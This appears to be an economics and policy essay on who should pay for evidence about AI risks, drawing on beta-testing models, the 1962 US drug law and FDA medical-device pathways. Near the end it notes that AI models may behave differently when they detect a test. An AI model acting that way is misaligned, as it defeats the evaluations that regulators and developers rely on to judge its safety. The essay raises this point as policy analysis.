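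In the first period, the developer can release the AI to everyone or run a "beta test" on a limited number of users. The more people use the AI, the more likely the developer is to learn how harmful it is. In the second period, the developer uses what it has learned to decide whether to sell the AI to everyone or withdraw it.

Suppose a user will pay *v*, each extra user causes expected harm *e* to every person, and there are *N* people. A developer that suffers as much as any one person will release the AI to everyone at once if *v* is at least *e*. Society would want that only if *v* were at least (*N* + 1)*e*, the combined harm to the population and the developer. In a country of 50 million people, the developer therefore counts about one 50-millionth of the harm. It will skip many beta tests that society would want. When it does run one, it will include too many users, because the test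 itself can harm outsiders. AISI's hacking exercise with Mythos 5, which affected real organisations, was a small example of that danger.

Economists usually recommend a Pigouvian tax, which charges a firm for the harm it does to others. Guerreiro and colleagues consider two versions. In one, the developer pays for harm after it occurs. This works if the developer and regulator agree about the risks, but an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases its AI too readily.

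In the earlier example, a developer that bears 30% of the harm will test if it accepts that the chance of a hazard is 10%, because it then expects to lose $15 million without the test and $12 million with it. If it believes the chance is only 3%, it expects to lose $4.5 million without the test and $5 million with it, so it doesn't test. If it had to pay for all of the harm, it would test unless it put the chance below 0.5%. Mild optimism would therefore matter little under full liability, but it matters much more when a developer would pay for only part of the damage, as is likely with AI.

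The other version taxes the developer in advance, based on the harm the regulator expects. To get the developer to make the right choices, the regulator has to adjust the tax for the developer's beliefs, charging optimists more. But the regulator cannot observe those beliefs, and a developer can pretend to be pessimistic to lower its tax.

Guerreiro and colleagues' solution is for the regulator to control the number of users directly, in two stages:

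1. If the expected outside harm is low enough, the regulator allows a full release. Otherwise it allows only a beta test and limits the number of users.
2. After the beta test, the regulator uses the results to approve a full release or order the developer to withdraw the AI.

This achieves the best possible outcome in the model without the regulator needing to know what the developer believes. But "best" here means best according to the regulator's beliefs about risk, so an agency that exaggerates the danger will hold back useful products, and one that underestimates it will approve harmful ones. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that making developers pay for harm works well when developers know much more than the regulator, the two mostly agree about the risks, and courts can enforce payment.

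The two-stage rule also works only if a release can be undone. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, the model can't be withdrawn. For such a release, the regulator can only allow it or forbid it beforehand.

Guerreiro and colleagues leave out the fixed costs of beta testing, so their result doesn't settle who should pay those costs. They note that with such costs, some AI systems would be neither tested nor released. The rule makes a developer's sales depend on the evidence, which removes the advantage of staying ignorant, but the developer, the regulator or taxpayers could pay for the test.

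### What pushes developers to test

Developers also have commercial reasons to look for hazards. The developer in the example would choose to test if a hazardous release cost it more than $120 million. That cost includes lost customers and a damaged reputation as well as court awards.

Customers give developers a strong reason to find faults that would hurt the customers themselves. A business will not pay much for an AI agent that might delete its files. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, users' fears of harm to themselves lower the price they will pay, but fears about harm to strangers do not. Developers also lose this incentive when users overlook a harm to themselves, as they may if relying on a chatbot gradually weakens their memory.

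It may be hard for a leading AI developer to hide bad results by saying nothing. In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, firms can hide them this way only because customers think the firms may not have investigated their products' risks. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI are known to test their models, so customers and reviewers have more reason to suspect that silence about a particular danger means the results were bad.

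Liability adds to the pressure, especially where a developer cannot pass the cost on. Guerreiro and colleagues cite recent efforts by major insurers to exclude AI from corporate liability policies. Insurers that do offer cover, however, might demand their own audits.

Some safety evidence costs developers almost nothing extra, because they need the same tests to build and sell their products. Results on long software tasks show customers how much work a model can do, and also help reviewers judge whether the model could automate AI research. Developers have less commercial reason to measure how much a model helps novices with dangerous biology, since few customers want that ability.

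### How much developers test by choice

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that developers do not avoid all unwelcome knowledge. Several companies ran biological tests that led them to add safeguards in 2025. Their behaviour fits the version of the example with a cheap fix, because a safeguard generally costs less than holding a model back.

There is also some evidence that developers will accept a costlier response. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave only selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos model. Guerreiro and colleagues describe this as just the kind of voluntary beta test their model predicts, in which a firm limits a release to learn about risks to society. When they first presented their work, people often found it implausible that a firm would do this. But according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the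 organisations were also meant to use the model to secure their own software. The case shows that a developer may give up sales for safety, but it is weaker evidence that a developer will do so just to learn more.

A developer that is willing to test may still test too little. Anthropic tests its models extensively and lets outside critics review its work, yet METR found gaps in its evidence, including a staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 that was too small. A larger survey would have been cheap compared with training a model, so expense can hardly have been the main obstacle. Haste or confidence in the answer could explain the small survey just as well as a wish to avoid bad news.

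The Active Site trial offers a rough check on spillover. Leading developers were willing to share the cost of research they could all use, but the trial was too small to detect moderate uplift reliably. By the earlier estimate, quadrupling its size would have added roughly $1.4 million in wages, plus laboratory costs, which is a small sum for these companies. Such a shortfall is to be expected when each developer gets only part of the benefit. But the organisers also expected far more participants to succeed than did, so they may have thought the trial was large enough.

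Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which has chosen to publish long reports and admit outside reviewers. A developer that tests less is also likely to publish less, so the public record probably makes the industry look more diligent than it is. Developers' choices are also not entirely free, because the European Union already has rules for the largest models and American developers know that Congress is considering its own. Some of what they do voluntarily may be an attempt to satisfy regulators or prevent stricter laws.

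## What happened when drug makers had to pay for the evidence?

Until 1962, an American company could sell a new medicine without showing that it worked. Since then, companies have had to prove a drug's benefit before selling it, and they usually pay for the trials. The effects of this change give some idea of what might happen if a law made AI developers do the same.

### How the burden of proof moved to companies

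The first federal drug law, passed in 1906, did not require companies to submit any information before selling a drug. The government could take a drug off the market only after showing that its label was false and misleading (Meadows 2006, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*). In 1912 Congress banned false claims about what a medicine could treat, but the government still had to prove that the seller meant to defraud buyers.

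It was hard to prove that a seller didn't believe in his remedy. Lee Barlett, a former shirt salesman, sold an extract of horsetail weed as a treatment for diabetes. The government took him to court and produced the death certificates of diabetics who had used it, but the jury ruled for Barlett. The law gave sellers a reason not to test their remedies, since someone who had never tested a remedy could claim to believe in it.

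In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a chemical relative of antifreeze killed 107 people, many of them children. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The default still favoured release, because a company could sell the drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Companies did not have to show that a drug worked, and they routinely sent new drugs to doctors and asked them to try the drugs on patients.

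The next change followed the thalidomide disaster. Doctors in Western Europe linked this sleeping pill to the birth of thousands of malformed babies. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept it off the American market. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 required companies to provide "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled" studies that a drug worked for its intended use. Such studies compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not. The requirement typically meant two clinical trials, according to *Celebrating a Public Health Milestone*, an FDA blog post. The amendments also reversed the default rule, so a company now had to wait for the FDA's explicit approval.

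Thalidomide was a safety failure, but the most novel part of the law concerned whether drugs worked. Senator Estes Kefauver had already held hearings on the poor science behind drug makers' claims, and the scandal gave Congress a chance to act. Steven Galson, who ran the FDA's drug centre when Meadows was writing, said that many drugs on the market before 1962 did not work for the uses on their labels. Galson had an interest in praising the FDA's record, but a review of those older drugs largely supports his claim.

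### The review of older drugs

Between 1938 and 1962, the FDA approved more than 3,400 drugs on evidence of safety alone. The 1962 law required it to find out whether they worked. According to the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences and its research arm, the National Research Council, to make the first assessment. The council's final report, *Drug Efficacy Study* (1969), lists the FDA and its parent department as sponsors, so taxpayers paid for the reviewers.

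The council assigned the work to 180 specialists in thirty panels, according to the National Academies' *The Drug Efficacy Study 1966-1969* (2013). The panels used the companies' written cases, further evidence they requested from the companies, the FDA's files and the medical literature. They judged every claim for every drug separately, making tens of thousands of decisions in about three years. They could work this fast because they were reviewing existing evidence instead of running trials.

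*A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* (Karst, 2016) reprints figures that the FDA gave to Congress. Companies were selling the roughly 3,400 products for more than 16,000 medical uses. By 1984 the FDA had found about 2,225 of the products effective for at least one use. It had not found the other 1,175 or so, about 35%, effective for any.

That does not mean a third of the drugs were useless, since some may have worked even though nobody had done a good study, and the FDA had not finished every case. On the other hand, a drug counted as effective even if it passed for only one of its five uses. Mintz (1969) reported in *FDA and Panalba* that the panels had covered 80% of the medicines Americans used. Manufacturers could not provide substantial evidence for one or more of their claims about a significant proportion of these products. After two decades of compulsory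 safety applications, there were still large gaps in what anyone knew about the drugs' benefits, because companies had often produced little evidence beyond what the law demanded.

Each finding was very useful to the public because the FDA also applied its conclusions to identical, related or similar products. The agency estimated that five of these were on sale for every product it had approved for safety, which would be about 17,000 more products.

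Acting on the findings took much longer than reaching them. Companies could ask for a hearing before the FDA withdrew a drug, and the agency's policy let them keep selling it in the meantime. On 27 May 2026 the FDA published its final decision on a group of hormone tablets under a docket opened in the 1970s, and five other proceedings were still open. In 2016 the national drug directory had nearly 250 entries for drugs with ingredients still under review, and the FDA had approved only about 50 of them.

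The default rule helps to explain the delay. Makers of old drugs could keep selling them while the question was open, so they had less reason to hurry than makers of new drugs, who earned nothing from a drug until they had produced the evidence. AI developers would also have less reason to hurry if a new law required evidence about models already on sale but let them keep selling those models until the regulator decided.

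### What the trials cost

Pivotal trials provide the main evidence of a drug's benefit. In *Variation in the estimated costs of pivotal clinical benefit trials*, Moore, Heyward and colleagues estimated the cost of these trials for 101 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2015 to 2017. Companies rarely publish what they spend, so the team entered 52 facts about each trial into software that the industry uses to price trials. The median cost was $48 million per drug, and for half of the drugs the cost was between $20 million and $102 million. The median per trial was $19 million, or about $41,000 per patient.

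| Pivotal trials per drug | Number of drugs | Median estimated cost per drug |
|---|---|---|
| One | 45 | $28 million |
| Two | 29 | $45 million |
| Three to eleven | 27 | $91 million |

A trial's cost depends most on the number of patients, which in turn depends on how small a benefit the trial has to detect. Halving the expected benefit roughly quadruples the number of patients needed, so comparing a new drug with one that already works is expensive. Trials of that kind enrolled a median of 653 patients, compared with 145 for trials with no comparison group. One trial for a rare metabolic disorder had four patients and cost about $2 million. Another cost nearly $350 million because it had to show that a heart-failure drug was at least about as good as an established one.

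Moore and colleagues call these costs modest for evidence that will guide the treatment of thousands or millions of people. Companies sometimes charge about as much to treat one patient, or a handful, as it cost to study one patient in the trial. Estimates of the full cost of developing a drug run from $648 million for cancer drugs to $2.8 billion for a wider range of drugs. The median cost of pivotal trials would be about 7% of the lower figure and 2% of the higher one.

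Those percentages probably make the burden look too small. They compare the cost of successful drugs' final trials with totals that usually include failed drugs and the return investors could have earned elsewhere. Moore and colleagues also left out what the company itself spends on designing the trial, overseeing the contractor and supplying the medicine. *Inclusion of phase III clinical trial costs in health economic evaluations* found higher figures, with published medians of up to $200 million for one late-stage trial. Final trials may still be a small part of the total, but companies also have to pay for earlier human trials. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* puts all clinical work at slightly more than half of total development cost in areas such as heart disease and infections, after counting failures and the cost of capital.

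Critics can also exaggerate the cost of requiring a second pivotal trial. It nearly doubles the cost of the pivotal trials, but this adds perhaps $20 million to a total development cost of at least several hundred million. Moore and colleagues' figures do not support the warning in *From Signal to Certainty*, an article on trials for a chronic lung disease, that requiring two pivotal trials could nearly double overall development costs.

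Drug trials also give a rough idea of what better evidence on AI might cost. By the earlier estimate, an uplift trial would need about 600 people to reliably detect a moderate effect on novices' laboratory work. At the drug industry's cost per patient, that trial would cost about $25 million. The estimate is probably too high, since the novices need no medical care, but even $25 million is only about half of what a typical drug maker spends on pivotal trials. It is also two and a half times CAISSI's annual budget.

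### Did the rule cost patients new drugs?

A company that has to pay for trials will drop some drugs it would otherwise have sold. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that companies introduced fewer new drugs after the 1962 amendments than before. If the missing drugs would have worked, patients may have lost more from the law than they gained.

A fall in the number of drugs does not show that the amendments harmed patients. The review of older drugs found no adequate evidence of benefit for about a third of the products approved before 1962, and keeping such products off the market would have lowered the count while doing patients little harm. Innovation also slowed in other countries, which might suggest a wider cause, such as a shortage of promising ideas. Economists who blamed the amendments replied that foreign companies had to plan for American rules too, because the United States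 was such a large part of the world market. If they were right, comparisons with other countries cannot show what would have happened without the amendments.

Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) avoided this problem in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* by comparing cancers with one another. The same law applies to all cancer drugs, but some take much longer to test. A company usually has to show that its drug helps patients live longer, so it must wait longer for results when patients would live for years without the drug. A private company paid for a three-year trial for advanced prostate cancer, while the government's National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial for prostate cancer that had not spread.

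Patents make a long trial especially unattractive. A US patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, and drug makers almost always file before human trials begin, so each extra year of testing takes a year from the period in which they can sell without competition. Suppose each year of a drug's useful life is worth a fraction *δ* of the year before, because people value later benefits less and a better drug may come along. If testing takes *t* years and the patent lasts *T* years, the share of the drug's useful life that the patent protects is

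1 − *δ*^(*T* − *t*)

With a 20-year patent and a yearly discount factor *δ* of 0.95 (an invented figure), the company has a monopoly for 58% of the drug's discounted useful life if testing takes three years, but only 10% if testing takes 18 years. The company will pay for the trial only if its expected profit from the protected years covers the cost. Society would also count the benefit from all the later years. If companies are more impatient than society, the gap between the trial's value to the company and its value to society is even wider.

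To see whether companies behave this way, Budish and colleagues matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival records. They sorted both into 201 groups by type of cancer and how far it had spread. Nearly 12,000 trials were for patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body, about 10% of whom survived five years. Half as many were for patients whose cancer had not spread, about 70% of whom survived that long. Fewer than 500 aimed to prevent cancer. Across the groups, each increase of ten percentage points in five-year survival went with about 9% fewer trials.

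Early cancers might be harder to study, or there might be less demand for new treatments. Blood cancers offer a way to check, because the FDA accepts blood cell counts and related measures in place of survival for leukaemias and lymphomas. Such a substitute, called a surrogate endpoint, can give an answer much sooner. Blood cancers had about 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, and among them longer survival did not go with fewer trials. Where patients survive only briefly and a surrogate saves little time, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials. That makes it less likely that blood cancers are just easier to research.

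A government would also prefer quick results, so a shortage of long trials does not by itself show that private companies choose badly. Budish and colleagues therefore compared private and public funding. A ten-point increase in survival was associated with about 9% fewer publicly funded trials, and the drop in private trials was roughly four percentage points larger. This comparison is less certain because the registry did not record who paid for about half of the trials. Among the trials with a known sponsor, about 120 ran for more than 20 years, and essentially all of those had public funding. The FDA had approved six drugs or vaccines to prevent cancer, and each approval relied either on a surrogate or on publicly funded trials.

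Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 would have lived about 890,000 more years in total if trials for other cancers had been as short as those for blood cancers. At $100,000 per year of life, that loss is worth $89 billion, with a plausible range of $7 billion to $172 billion. The estimate assumes that the faster trials would still give the right answer, so it doesn't measure the harm done by the 1962 law. It also includes more than the effect of private incentives, because society gains too whenever a sound trial finishes sooner.

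A surrogate is useful only if it predicts what matters to patients. In prostate cancer, levels of a protein called PSA rise with the extent of the disease, but the protein does not drive the disease, so a drug that lowers PSA might not help anyone live longer. AI benchmarks can have the same weakness. In the Active Site trial, models with high benchmark scores did not clearly help novices. An approval rule that accepted benchmark scores could therefore lead developers to spend a lot on quick tests while the harder question stayed open. Finding a surrogate that predicts the outcome may take years, and much of the benefit goes to other companies. That is one reason public money funded the study behind the standard measures for heart drugs.

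### The case for making AI developers prove more

In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argues that the FDA's power to keep products off the market produces knowledge as well as safety. People knew little about how drugs worked until companies needed evidence to sell them. AI is similarly opaque. The largest technology companies can treat fines as an ordinary business expense, but they could not do the same with a rule that stopped them selling a product until they had produced the evidence.

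The history of drugs solidly supports this argument. Companies knew how to run controlled studies of their older drugs, but the review found that many had not run them, or had not run them well enough. These companies behaved like the developer in the earlier example, which would turn down even a free test unless its sales depended on the result.

AI Now also wants regulators to ask for proof of benefit. Reviewers of AI mostly look for dangers, but a regulator cannot decide whether a risk is worth taking without knowing how the product benefits people. The institute accepts that nobody yet has a sound way to measure the benefits of some uses of AI. The regulator would have to either apply a strict rule that keeps those products off the market or accept weak evidence.

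A law can make companies pay for evidence without giving others access to it. According to the AI Now Institute, Congress first required the FDA to publish the analysis behind its approvals, and companies to share some of their trial data, in 2007, 45 years after the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. If an AI law required tests but let developers keep the results secret, reviewers might make better decisions about individual models while outside researchers learned very little.

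The institute takes no position on whether the United States should have an "FDA for AI". It notes that the FDA's requirements reduce competition between drug companies, and that the fees companies pay towards reviews may give them influence over the agency. It also thinks approval would work better for a particular application, such as a tool for diagnosing a disease, than for the general-purpose model it runs on. A regulator can check whether the tool finds the disease, but may be unable to list in advance all the harms a general-purpose model could do.

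### Test methods, patents and changing products

The 1962 law specified what kind of evidence companies had to produce. Controlled trials were still developing, but pharmacologists at Kefauver's hearings could already explain how a good study differed from a typical one. According to the FDA's history of clinical trials, the agency then spent decades refining the standard and took over work on testing that medical and pharmacists' organisations had done voluntarily. An approval rule for AI might likewise help to create settled methods, so the current lack of them is not in itself a reason to reject such a rule.

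But the drug law started with an easier question than AI review does. A controlled trial can show whether a drug helps because the benefit should appear in many of the patients who take it. The most serious AI risks may appear very rarely, or only when a model behaves differently than it did in testing. Drug trials are also poor at finding rare harms. The median number of patients in Moore and colleagues' trials was 495. Even if all 495 took the drug and none had a particular side effect, it could still affect up to one patient in 165, at the usual 95% confidence level. The 1962 law is therefore much stronger evidence that companies will answer a well-defined question about benefit than that they could rule out a rare catastrophe. For AI, someone would first have to work out which tests could support a claim of safety, and a developer that pays only for tests of its own model has little reason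 to do that.

Patents help drug makers recover what they spend on trials, but Budish and colleagues cite estimates that drug makers capture only about 2% to 20% of the value their inventions create for society. AI developers may have only a short time to recover the cost of trials before a better model appears. An eight-week laboratory trial followed by six months of analysis could take up much of that time. If approval had to wait for such trials, developers would favour questions they could answer quickly, just as drug companies favour cancers that need only short trials.

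The cost alone would not stop the largest developers. The median cost of a drug's pivotal trials, $48 million, is slightly less than a tenth of a year's revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. If that developer released four models a year and had to spend that much on each, the tests would take almost two-fifths of its revenue. A fixed price for approval would also be a much heavier burden for a small company than for a leading one.

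How often a developer would have to pay depends on when a changed model counts as a new product. A drug's active ingredient stays the same after approval, so a good trial can remain useful for decades. In 2026 the FDA was able to settle a dispute from the 1970s because the hormone tablets still contained the same kinds of drug. But AI developers update their models, and the AI Now Institute points out that companies that buy a model may fine-tune it, or train it further for their own purposes. The original developer may then have paid to test a different model from the one people use.

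A regulator could require new tests after every change to a model, but the cost would discourage small improvements, including safety fixes. It could instead let one approval cover later versions, but the original results might no longer hold. The FDA faced a simpler form of this choice when it applied each finding about an older drug to similar products. To do the same for AI, a regulator would need a reliable way to tell which changes leave a model's safety results intact. Finding one is a question for evaluation science, and the answer would be useful to every developer.

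## Does the first applicant pay for answers that later ones use free?

Drugs are alike enough that one kind of controlled trial suits most of them, but medical devices range from ventilator tubing to pacemakers, and a test that suits one may be useless for another. So the FDA often has to work out how to judge a new kind of device while its maker waits, and competitors can then use the answer.

### Three routes to market

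Congress gave the FDA authority over medical devices in 1976, and the agency sorts them into three classes by risk. According to NTIA's *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, most Class I devices need no review before sale, most Class II devices need a notification, and most Class III devices need full approval.

For full approval, a company runs clinical studies and must provide reasonable assurance that its device is safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*. For 510(k) clearance, a less demanding route, the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate, and usually needs no clinical data.

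A new device with no predicate goes into Class III automatically, even if it poses little danger. Since 1997, its maker has been able to use the De Novo route instead. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) describes this as a request to go straight into Class I or II, which the company supports by showing that best practices can assure safety and effectiveness. Once the FDA agrees, later companies can cite the device as a predicate.

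| Route | Usual use | Main evidence | Average cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full approval | High-risk devices | Clinical studies of the device itself | $75 million |
| De Novo | New devices of low or moderate risk | Proof that known controls are enough to make the device safe and effective | Not in the survey figures |
| 510(k) clearance | Moderate-risk devices like one already on sale | Comparison with the predicate, usually without clinical data | $24 million |

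The costs come from a 2010 survey that Rogers cites, in which 204 mostly young companies reported what they had spent on dealing with the FDA.

A later company gets more for free through 510(k) clearance than through full approval. Under full approval, it still has to study its own device, but it can learn from earlier cases which studies the FDA will accept. With 510(k) clearance, it can also rely on the FDA's decision about another company's device.

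### Seven extra months

*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) has the best evidence on the disadvantage of going first. It uses FDA records of high-risk devices that won full approval between 1977 and 2007 to compare the first device of each type, as defined by FDA product codes, with those that followed. The first device spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than the next company's device, which implies about 28 months instead of 21. Stern estimated that a delay of this length is equivalent to raising the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market by at least 7%.

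An earlier version, in Stern's thesis, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), puts the delay at 16% to 21% of the time a pioneer could expect to have the market to itself. It also cites research that found no such penalty for drugs, where the second drug in a market took about a week longer to approve than the first.

Stern tested whether the delays occur because FDA scientists need time to understand a new technology, and found that the first device under a new product code took longer even when its technology was familiar. Implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, were one such technology. The FDA approved the first in 1984, so its reviewers knew how they worked by 1997, when it began giving new codes to some models because their design had changed, for example by adding a second electrode. Once Stern accounted for new codes, whether the technology was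 new did not help explain the delays.

That leaves companies uncertain about what an application should contain. Stern (2013), answering questions about the research, said that companies commonly complain that they don't know in advance what regulators will ask for, and that talks with the FDA often begin only after clinical trials are under way. A company may then find that its trials have measured the wrong thing.

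Published guidance seems to help later entrants a lot. Stern looked at nine types of device for which the FDA had issued formal guidance. Approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, according to the Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* reports a reduction of 6.6 months for drug-coated stents but only 2.8 months for heart valves.

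The 6.1-month saving goes to later entrants, so guidance that comes after the first device makes the pioneer's disadvantage larger. It therefore shouldn't be subtracted from the pioneer's 7.2-month penalty. Guidance might save a pioneer a similar amount of time if the FDA published it before the first application, but Stern's figures don't show that. The FDA also tends to know more about a device by the time it writes guidance, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

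### Why it can pay to be second

Suppose two companies could each sell a new device. In this invented example, working out an acceptable test costs $30 million and running it costs $10 million. Before those costs, the first company on the market would earn $45 million and the second $25 million. The first would pay for both steps and keep $5 million, while the second would pay only to run the test and keep $15 million. Either company would go ahead if it had no rival, but each would rather follow the other, so both may wait.

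If the regulator had already published an acceptable test, going first would leave a company with $35 million, and both companies would hurry. Sharing a test saves more as the number of applicants grows. Ten companies would spend $400 million in total if each worked out its own test, but $130 million if they shared one.

Actual pioneers may do better than the one in this example. Stern agreed in 2013 that being alone on the market has advantages that could offset the delay. Small companies are the least able to wait for those advantages. The Smith School of Business reports that the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. That fits the idea that the delay deters constrained firms, but they might also avoid new kinds of device because the research is expensive.

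Some evidence also suggests that companies benefit when a competitor goes first. Stern's thesis examined votes by more than 1,500 outside experts at 110 FDA advisory meetings. Experts with financial conflicts of interest were 18% more likely to vote for a new device, and those with ties to the applicant's competitors accounted for most of the difference. Those with conflicts were no more likely to vote for a new drug. Stern considers this consistent with experts helping to "pave the way" for later products. If so, these experts valued setting a precedent more than keeping a rival off the market.

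### Paying reviewers by the hour

In nuclear power, the first applicant's costs can be large. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges applicants for each hour its reviewers work, so a company with an unfamiliar design also pays for the time they spend learning about it. NuScale, the first company to get the commission's approval for a small modular reactor design, said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour developing the information for its application. Much of that work was specific to NuScale's reactor, so a rival could reuse only part of it.

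The ADVANCE Act of 2024 moved some of the cost of review to taxpayers. Since October 2025, applicants with advanced reactor designs have paid less than half the normal hourly rate, because their rate leaves out most of the agency's overhead. The Act also allows prizes that would refund the licensing fees of the first companies to reach certain milestones, if Congress provides the money. Neither measure pays for an applicant's own tests and engineering.

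Lower fees for AI reviews would have the same limit. They would help a developer pay for the reviewers' time, but somebody would still have to work out what a convincing test looks like.

### When the FDA moves a device to a lighter class

Once many companies have sold a type of device for years, the FDA may know enough about it to ask for less evidence. Rogers studied what happened when the agency moved whole types of device to a lower class, comparing them with similar types that stayed in the same class.

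The FDA moved twelve device types from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, so their makers could use 510(k) clearance instead of full approval. Patent filings and new device submissions rose by roughly 140% to 340%, depending on the comparison group. Entry by new companies rose by 600%, but only from about one every ten years to seven for a typical device type. Companies with the least experience of the FDA increased their submissions by about 850%, and the most experienced by about 50%. Not knowing how to deal with the FDA had evidently been a large part of the barrier.

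Reclassification can take a long time if the evidence belongs to the companies that paid for it. Soft contact lenses took nearly a decade to move to Class II, in 1994, and Rogers attributes the delay largely to the FDA's reliance on manufacturers' proprietary data. Earlier applicants had in effect paid for the answer, but the agency could not simply pass it on to others.

Rogers also studied moves from Class II to Class I, which removed the need for clearance. Entry by new companies rose 72%. Patent filings rose about 62%, but the increase was not statistically significant against Rogers's preferred comparison group. Reports of hospitalizations fell 61% to 71% relative to what Rogers would otherwise have expected.

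Devices became safer after the FDA stopped checking them, which Rogers attributes to liability. In the 1990s, FDA clearance gave many companies a defence against injury lawsuits, and they lost it when their devices moved to Class I. Safety improved most at large companies, which had the most to lose in court, and less at small ones, which could escape large payments through bankruptcy. A later group of devices, which had no such defence before moving to Class I in 2015, showed no improvement.

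Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a discussion of an earlier draft, doubts the safety figures. The FDA's database of adverse events added new kinds of report between 1991 and 1996, and included manufacturers' reports only from 1996. Many of the devices moved to Class I soon afterwards, so the trends before the move come from a period when the database was missing many reports. The similarity of those trends is therefore weak evidence that the two groups would have stayed similar without the move.

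Rogers has since tried to deal with such problems, for example by dividing serious events by medical procedures where the data allowed it, and the decline remained. But the 2015 result does not settle whether liability or the growth of the database explains the earlier decline. Under either explanation, there should be no improvement that year, because nothing had changed in court and the database had stopped changing in that way. The difference between large and small companies is better evidence for liability.

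Patents are also an imperfect measure of what patients gain. Fiedler calls the overall effect on welfare murky, partly because it depends on research costs and on changes in quality that the study does not measure. He also doubts that the results for the twelve Class III types apply to other high-risk devices, because the FDA chose to downgrade those types and not the others.

The move from Class III to Class II is the more relevant one for AI, because companies no longer have to run clinical trials after it. The evidence on safety is weakest for this move. Rogers found no consistent change, but the preferred estimate suggests a sizeable rise in hospital cases. Rogers also estimated that the move made devices safer only if the type of device had existed for more than about 30 years, by which time companies and regulators had seen most of the ways it could fail.

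Rogers' study also does not show that the FDA asks too much of new devices. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, built an economic model of the tradeoff in device testing between earlier access and the risk of poor products. They could not distinguish US policy from the best policy in their model, and found that the European Union would benefit from more testing.

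### What AI-enabled devices inherited

The FDA has let more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices onto the market, about 96% of them through 510(k) clearance. Kim (2026) argues in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* that this is a serious mistake. Annual approvals grew from 18 in 2016 to 235 in 2024, and only 16 of 1,247 devices were in Class III.

A company chooses a category mainly by what its device is for, and many categories are older than the AI products now in them. A program that uses deep learning to outline parts of the body in a scan can be in the same category as one that lets a doctor adjust the scan's brightness. Class II categories are supposed to have special controls, which are requirements written for that type of device. Kim found that the five largest categories, which contain nearly half of all AI-enabled devices, had no special controls designed for AI.

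A cleared device can also become the predicate for the next one, so many devices come at the end of a long chain of clearances, and some chains go back to products sold before 1976. Even if every comparison in the chain is reasonable, small losses can add up. Suppose a reviewer accepts any program whose tumour detection rate is at most two percentage points below its predicate's (again an invented figure). After ten clearances, a detection rate of 95% could fall to 75%. Comparing each program with the original would prevent this.

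Older figures suggest that the evidence was often thin. Stanford HAI's *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices* (2022) covers 130 AI devices that the FDA allowed onto the market from 2015 to 2020. Companies had tested 97% of them only on existing data, without following new patients. The public record included no testing at more than one site for 72% of the devices, and lacked basic facts such as the sample size for 45%. Some companies may have done more testing than they published. The researchers also tested a model that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and found that its performance could drop when developers had relied on a single site.

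So later entrants that rely on an earlier answer may also be relying on weak evidence. It is much less clear how often this has harmed patients. Kim says 510(k) has no testing requirements, which goes too far. Companies usually don't need clinical data, but the FDA can still ask for other tests of how a device performs.

There is a good case for a route like this. Repeating a clinical trial after every small improvement would waste money and could delay repairs to faulty products. The FDA also lacks the staff to give every device a full review. By Kim's count, about 750 of the roughly 950 devices that reach the market each quarter use 510(k).

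Most devices come through 510(k), so 510(k) devices would account for most recalls even if they were no more likely to fail than others. Critics often point out that most recalled devices came through this route, and Stern said in 2013 that this was true of the vast majority of recent recalls, but a fair comparison would need the recall rate for each route. It would also have to allow for the greater inherent danger of devices that go through full approval.

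The defence is strongest for a device that closely resembles a well-tested predicate. It is weaker for a neural network whose predicate was ordinary software, because two programs can have the same purpose but fail in different ways. Devices that use generative AI resemble older software even less, and the FDA sought comments in 2026 on how to regulate them.

### The first developer to reach a new level of capability

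A leading AI developer is likely to be the first to find that the existing tests no longer work. METR's software tasks, for example, were too easy for Mythos 5. If Anthropic had needed an upper limit on the model's abilities before release, it would have had to wait for METR or somebody else to write harder tasks. A rival that reached the same level six months later could have used those tasks straight away.

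A delay could hurt an AI pioneer more than a device pioneer. A seven-month delay took up a fifth or less of a device pioneer's expected time alone on the market. An AI pioneer's lead may be shorter than seven months, in which case rivals would catch up before the review ended.

If a rule held back models with new abilities, a developer would benefit from arguing that its model was no more dangerous than one already on sale. NTIA suggested that premarket notification, which relies on this kind of comparison, could be instructive for AI systems of limited risk. It would work badly for the most capable models, because two models with similar benchmark scores may behave very differently when they detect a test. A chain of such comparisons could also let the risk rise a little with each release.

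In the device record, the cost of going first deterred mainly small companies. The largest AI developers have far more money and strong commercial reasons to release first, so the record does not show that this cost would stop them. A more likely danger is that a hurried first applicant and a reviewer with only ten business days will settle for a weak test, which later developers then treat as the standard.

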